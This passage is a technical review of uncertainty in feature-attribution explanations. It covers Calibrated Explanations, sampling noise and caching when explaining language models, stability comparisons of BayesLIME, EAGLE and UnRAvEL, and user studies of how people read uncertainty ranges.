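*Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) addresses a third kind of uncertainty, whether the model's probabilities match reality. The method sets aside some labelled data and uses them to convert the model's score into a probability. It does this twice, once assuming that the explained input's true label is 0 and once assuming it is 1, which gives a lower probability p₀ and an upper probability p₁. The calibrated probability is p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). A feature's weight is the calibrated probability of the original input minus the average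 calibrated probability after changing that feature.

Suppose an applicant's calibrated probability of repayment is 0.70, and changing their income lowers it to 0.50 on average, with a range of 0.42 to 0.56. The weight of income is then 0.20, with a range of 0.14 to 0.28. For the same change, the black box's raw output might fall from 0.95 to 0.60, a drop of 0.35. This drop is outside the range because the range describes the change in the calibrated probability, not the black box's behaviour.

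The method uses neither a surrogate nor random perturbations, so repeated runs give identical explanations. Its range is incomplete because the formula uses the single value 0.70 for the original input and ignores that input's own p₀ and p₁. The calibration guarantee also applies only to inputs that resemble the labelled data, and an applicant with an altered income may not resemble them. *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* (Löfström et al.) extends the approach to models that predict a quantity.

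### When the answers are random

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. The regression's noise term then includes this randomness as well as the surrogate's misfit.

Suppose the two-feature black box is a language model that answers yes or no, and 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 are now its probabilities of answering yes. The analyst records 1 for yes and 0 for no. The infinite-sample coefficient of the first feature is still 0.45. But if the probability of yes is p, the recorded answer has variance p(1 − p), which averages 0.1575 over the four patterns, while the squared misfit is only 0.0056. After 100 queries, the least-squares margin is ±0.16 instead of ±0.03, and returning to ±0.03 takes about 2,900 queries.

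Real noise in the model's outputs also changes which techniques are useful. Covert and Lee's complementary pairs cancel misfit but not random answers, so here they would reduce the variance by only about 3%. A better-fitting surrogate also reduces only misfit. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) added random noise to the outputs and found that its tree-based estimator had the largest advantage when the noise was small. Uneven proximity weights are still a problem because BayesLIME assumes that noise grows with distance, and there is no reason to expect sampling noise to do so. The sandwich variance again corrects for this.

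Repeated queries, which are useless with a deterministic black box, can now separate noise from misfit. Half the average squared difference between two answers to the same prompt estimates the noise variance. Subtracting it from the residual variance leaves the squared misfit. In the example, this means subtracting 0.1575 from 0.163, which would take thousands of repeats to do accurately. A large misfit would take far fewer.

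Small effects are especially expensive to measure. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the variance of a Shapley value estimated from K random subsets as

(Var[Δ] + 2σ²) / K

where Δ is the change in the expected output when the feature is added, and σ² is the noise variance. The noise counts twice because each change compares two answers. With a σ² of 0.1575, estimating an importance of 0.05 to within a standard error of 0.01 takes at least 3,150 subsets, or 6,300 queries.

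Reusing stored answers hides this noise and, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) warn in *llmSHAP*, can make the model seem less random than it is. They compare Shapley values computed with and without a cache that keeps the first answer to each subset of the prompt. With the cache, the values add up exactly to the difference in value between the full and the empty prompt, as Shapley values should. Without it, the same subset can get different answers in different parts of the calculation, so the sum is no longer guaranteed to match. Averaging several answers per subset makes the values more stable but doesn't restore the guarantee.

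A cache would also make BayesLIME's intervals too narrow. In the yes/no example, suppose the cache stores "yes" for the pattern with both features on and "no" for the other three. After 100 cached queries, least squares would give 0.50 ± 0.10 for the first feature. But only four of the answers are independent, and the coefficient they determine has a standard deviation of 0.40 between runs.

BayesSHAP has a related problem even without a cache. Captum's code queries the model once with the full input and once with the empty input, and gives these two queries enormous weights. If the answers are yes/no, this forces the coefficients to add up to −1, 0 or 1. The interval for the sum would therefore have almost no width, even though the expected sum is 0.8. An analyst should query these two prompts many times and use the averages.

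If another language model scores the answers, its scoring adds a second source of noise. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) splits the variance of a summary's score into variation between summaries and variation between evaluations of the same summary. Scoring the same summary repeatedly reduces only the variation between evaluations.

A statistical test may be simpler than a regression for finding out whether one particular change to a prompt has any effect. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test that samples several answers to the original prompt and several to the changed one. It measures how similar the answers are within the first group and between the groups, then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the groups to estimate how large a difference would arise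 by chance. The test detects only differences that the chosen similarity measure registers, and it doesn't divide the effect among features.

The analyst can avoid most of the sampling noise by explaining the probability of one fixed answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt by how much its presence raises the probability of the response the model gave. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) fits a LIME-style surrogate to such probabilities. Commercial models often don't provide these probabilities, so it uses a smaller open model to calculate the probability of the larger model's answer. The coefficients then describe the smaller model, and an interval around them wouldn't account for the difference between the two models.

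Even these probabilities can vary between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found this variation on several types of processor, most noticeably for tokens that are neither very likely nor very unlikely. It doesn't come from random sampling, so an analyst can't remove it by setting the temperature to zero.

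## Are Bayesian explanations more stable, and do people gain from them?

A Bayesian method might give steadier explanations even if its intervals leave out much of the uncertainty. Slack and colleagues report that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are on average 53% more stable than LIME and SHAP. That figure refers to what *Uncertainty in XAI* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024), a review, calls robustness, which means that slightly different inputs get similar explanations, provided the model itself treats them similarly. The review calls a method stable if repeated runs on the same input agree.

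### Explanations of similar inputs

Slack and colleagues measured how fast an explanation changes as the input changes:

L(xᵢ) = max ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The maximum is over inputs xⱼ close to xᵢ, and φᵢ and φⱼ are the two lists of coefficients. A lower value means a more stable explanation. The comparison used 40 test points from each of four datasets: COMPAS, German Credit, MNIST images of the digit 4 and ImageNet photographs of French bulldogs. The Bayesian methods gave significantly more stable explanations in every case except BayesSHAP on German Credit, where the difference was not significant.

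The Bayesian regression can't explain BayesLIME's gain, because it gives the same coefficients as LIME for the same perturbations. Slack and colleagues ran the Bayesian methods with focused sampling, so they were comparing two ways of choosing queries. Each batch contained half of all the queries, so focused sampling could update its scores only once or twice.

Focused sampling could lower L by reducing sampling noise, because L reflects noise as well as real differences between explanations. Suppose two inputs 0.1 apart would have identical coefficients for 20 features with unlimited samples, and each estimated coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs. The two sets of estimates will typically be about 0.063 apart, so L will be about 0.63, when without noise it would be zero.

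Less noise is probably not the whole explanation, though. If a 53% gain means that L fell by 53%, then for noise alone to explain it, sampling noise would have to fall by as much as if there were 4.5 times as many queries. If it means that 1/L rose by 53%, the figure is still 2.3 times as many. In the earlier ImageNet test, focused sampling saved only about a third of the queries, which is equivalent to having 1.5 times as many.

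Focused sampling may also have made the explanations less local. It favours distant perturbations, which partly cancels the proximity weights. Two nearby inputs get more similar explanations if each explanation averages over a wider area. In the extreme case, one linear model for the whole dataset would give every input the same coefficients and an L of zero. For BayesSHAP, the prior is another possible cause, because it penalises large coefficients while KernelSHAP has no penalty, and halving every coefficient halves L.

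Running BayesLIME with random sampling would separate these effects. With LIME's settings, it should score the same as LIME apart from chance.

### Repeated runs on one input

Chugh and colleagues tested the other kind of stability by explaining 50 inputs from each of six datasets several times, with 500 queries per run, and measuring the Jaccard similarity of the five top-ranked features. Two lists score 0.67 if they share four features and 0.43 if they share three. The table shows seven of the nine methods they compared. GLIME draws perturbations close to the input instead of giving distant ones less weight, and Tilia uses a small decision tree as the surrogate.

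| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult income | Telescope signals | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.765 | 0.755 |
| BayLIME | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.648 | 0.720 | 0.739 |
| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.861 | 0.825 |
| Tilia | 0.834 | 0.721 | 0.783 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
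| GLIME | 0.635 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.624 | 0.519 | 0.920 |
| UnRAvEL | 0.501 | 0.332 | 0.276 | 0.427 | 0.148 | 0.099 |

BayesLIME and LIME are practically tied. BayesLIME scores better on three datasets and worse on three, with an average lead of 0.007. Scores vary between inputs with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, so an average over 50 inputs has a standard error of about 0.015. Only the ImageNet gap is clearly larger than this error. BayLIME is also close to LIME, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that BayLIME is no more consistent than LIME without an informative prior.

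EAGLE's lead is larger and appears on every dataset, although Tilia beats it on COMPAS and GLIME beats it on ImageNet. On the income data, LIME's score corresponds to two runs differing by about one feature. EAGLE scores 0.822, which a method would get if nearly half the pairs of runs had identical feature lists and the rest differed by one feature.

EAGLE's lead can't be credited to its acquisition rule alone, because its prior is also stronger than BayesLIME's, and that by itself can change how well runs agree. Running BayesLIME with EAGLE's prior, or EAGLE with random sampling, would isolate the rule's effect. According to the EAGLE paper's abstract, EAGLE is also more stable across a neighbourhood, but the stability experiments compare only repeated runs on the same input.

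The kernel may matter more than any of these choices. LIME scored 0.704 on ImageNet here with 500 queries and a wide kernel, while two of Tan and colleagues' runs scored below 0.4 with a very narrow kernel and over 30 times as many queries. The comparison is rough because the images and models differ, but an analyst who wants steadier explanations should check the kernel before switching to a Bayesian method.

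Runs can also agree without the explanation being any better. For example, fixing the random seed makes every run identical. DLIME, another method in the comparison, is designed to be deterministic by taking its perturbations from clusters in the dataset. It should score 1, yet Chugh and colleagues report scores between 0.121 and 0.409. Presumably something else changed between runs, such as the clustering, so the scores of the competing methods may depend heavily on how the researchers ran them.

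### UnRAvEL's contradictory results

UnRAvEL has the lowest score in the table on every dataset, but it clearly beat LIME in its own paper. There, Saini and Prasad reported Jaccard distance, which is one minus the similarity, so lower is better. On what appears to be the same income dataset, they report distances of 0.288 for UnRAvEL and 0.520 for LIME, equivalent to similarities of 0.712 and 0.480. Chugh and colleagues report similarities of 0.276 for UnRAvEL and 0.669 for LIME.

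The set-ups differ. Saini and Prasad used 100 queries, 10 inputs per dataset and 50 runs per input. They explained support vector machines, whose output changes smoothly, while Chugh and colleagues explained random forests on the tabular datasets, whose output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. After 100 queries, UnRAvEL targets points that typically differ from the explained input by only about a fifth of a feature's standard deviation. The forest's output may hardly change over that distance, in which case the ranking would be largely random.

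Saini and Prasad's other results fit this explanation. On their three classification datasets, UnRAvEL's similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 and LIME's from 0.17 to 0.48. UnRAvEL's advantage was much smaller on their two regression datasets, where the black box was also a collection of trees. It scored 0.46 against LIME's 0.34 on one, and 0.30 against 0.31 on the other.

The image scores suggest that the rankings were close to random. Two random sets of five patches have an average similarity of 0.15 when drawn from 20 patches and 0.06 when drawn from 50. UnRAvEL scored 0.148 on MNIST, with 20 patches, and 0.099 on ImageNet, with 50. A confident image classifier may also respond very little to small changes in an intact image. Someone may also have entered distances in a table of similarities by mistake, since 0.276 is close to the original distance of 0.288. Running both methods again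 on one classifier with the same number of queries would settle the question.

### A test with masked digits

Slack and colleagues also tested their explanations on 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science. The team masked the regions of handwritten digits that an explanation ranked as most important, then asked the participants to identify the digits. If the explanation had found the informative regions, the digit should be hard to recognise. The participants were wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME's regions masked and 25.7% with LIME's.

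The test used 15 images that the classifier had recognised correctly. For each image, Slack and colleagues computed explanations with seven sample sizes, from about 3 to 3,200 perturbations, and kept one per method. For LIME they kept the explanation with the highest fidelity, which measures how well the surrogate reproduces the black box. For BayesLIME they kept the one with the highest density of the error at zero, a quantity they call error uncertainty.

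Since the Bayesian regression doesn't change the coefficients, this experiment mainly tested the two selection criteria. If the researchers measured fidelity on the perturbations used for the fit, selecting by fidelity may have favoured explanations based on too few queries, because a surrogate can fit a handful of outputs closely whatever the black box does. Always choosing the explanation with the largest sample would avoid that problem without any Bayesian calculation. Including this option in the experiment would show whether the error density helps select explanations.

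The statistical evidence is also modest. Slack and colleagues report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which would be about 0.056 in a two-tailed test. This p-value is inconsistent with the standard error of 0.003 they give for both error rates, which would make the five-point difference almost 12 standard errors and the p-value far smaller. The p-value implies a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points for the difference. With only 15 images, a few unusual digits could also strongly influence the result.

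Participants were asked to name a digit, not to interpret an interval, so the experiment doesn't show whether people understand credible intervals or make better decisions with them. *Uncertainty in XAI* objects to masking tests in general because they deliberately make the image less useful, so they can't give direct evidence that an explanation helps anyone. Masking also measures which regions people need, which may differ from the regions a classifier relies on.

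### How people use uncertainty in an explanation

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) directly tested ranges around feature importances. Participants used a model's score from 0 to 100 to help them decide whether to accept or reject each wine. An explanation split the score into contributions from chemical properties such as alcohol. Some measurements were uncertain, and one version of the explanation showed how much that uncertainty could change each contribution. The preregistered analysis included 131 people recruited online.

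Showing the ranges made decisions slower but not better. Participants took 18.3 seconds per wine with the ranges and 15.3 seconds without them. They made 12.0 correct decisions out of 15 with the ranges and 12.6 without, but the difference was not significant. Their trust in the system and their confidence didn't change significantly either. When they saw the ranges, people with a low tolerance for uncertainty gave scores further from the model's than more tolerant people did.

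In separate interviews, people interpreted the ranges differently. Two participants focused on the worst case and lowered their scores, while another used the upper end to justify accepting a borderline wine. One became less certain of the total score, although the ranges only broke down an uncertainty that the system had already shown. Another participant thought that a wine's low vinegar taint should raise its score, but the explanation gave the low taint a contribution of −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0. Because the range included the positive effect she already believed in, she used it to justify adding a full point to her own estimate.

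The experiment didn't test whether showing uncertainty helps people notice when a model or an explanation is wrong, which is where ranges might help most. Wang and colleagues deliberately used wines that the model scored accurately, so following it was usually right. Their ranges also came from noisy measurements, whereas a developer can often narrow BayesLIME's intervals by running more queries before showing the explanation. Doing so would fit their recommendation to reduce the uncertainty first and then show what remains.

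Wang and colleagues tested a way to reduce the uncertainty of explanations by shrinking the contributions of uncertain features and shifting some of the weight to other features. With these explanations, participants trusted the system more and made 13.9 correct decisions instead of 12.6. But Wang and colleagues warn that people may wrongly conclude that a feature hardly affects the model when its contribution has been shrunk. A strong prior in a Bayesian surrogate carries a similar risk, because people may trust its narrower intervals more even if the coefficients describe the black box less accurately.

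Even people with technical experience can misread uncertainty. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool for visualising how features interact and tests it on people with extensive machine-learning experience. They were initially confused about what the displayed uncertainty meant, and one thought it was the uncertainty of the model's prediction. BayesLIME users could easily make the same mistake. A narrow interval around the importance of income doesn't mean that the model's prediction for the applicant is certain, so a label such as "range due to limited sampling" would be safer than "uncertainty".

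Other recent studies are more positive, but they concern different kinds of uncertainty or measure opinions instead of decisions. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants who saw visual explanations put more trust in the model that was objectively more certain. That is an appropriate response to uncertainty about predictions, but it doesn't show that people can interpret a range around a coefficient. *The effect of explainable AI and uncertainty quantification* (2025) reports that explanations and uncertainty estimates made AI more usable for 131 medical students in Singapore and China. It also found that the students needed context for the uncertainty and clinically relevant explanations.

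Explanations can also make people follow a model too readily. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked 1,200 people to identify biological species in images. AI assistance made them more accurate. Adding an explanation to the model's prediction didn't significantly improve their accuracy further, but it made them copy the prediction more often, even when it was wrong. An interval might reduce this copying by making people more cautious, or increase it by making the explanation look more scientific.

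Research on uncertainty in explanations has paid little attention to such questions. In *Concerning Uncertainty*, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers, including those that introduced BayesLIME, BayLIME and UnRAvEL. They found that most evaluations focused on the model, with limited attention to users, and that papers reported calibration, coverage and stability inconsistently. The survey covers only peer-reviewed papers published up to April 2025, so it misses the most recent work.

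A direct test of BayesLIME could use the COMPAS explanation in which the intervals overlapped after 100 perturbations and separated after 2,000. One group would see the intervals and another only the coefficients, and both would say which feature matters most or that they can't tell from the evidence. The test should also include precise but misleading explanations, such as the spam filter's narrow interval around 0.4 for a word whose deletion lowers the score by 0.8. Seeing that interval would leave readers worse off if they took it as a prediction of what happens when they delete the word.
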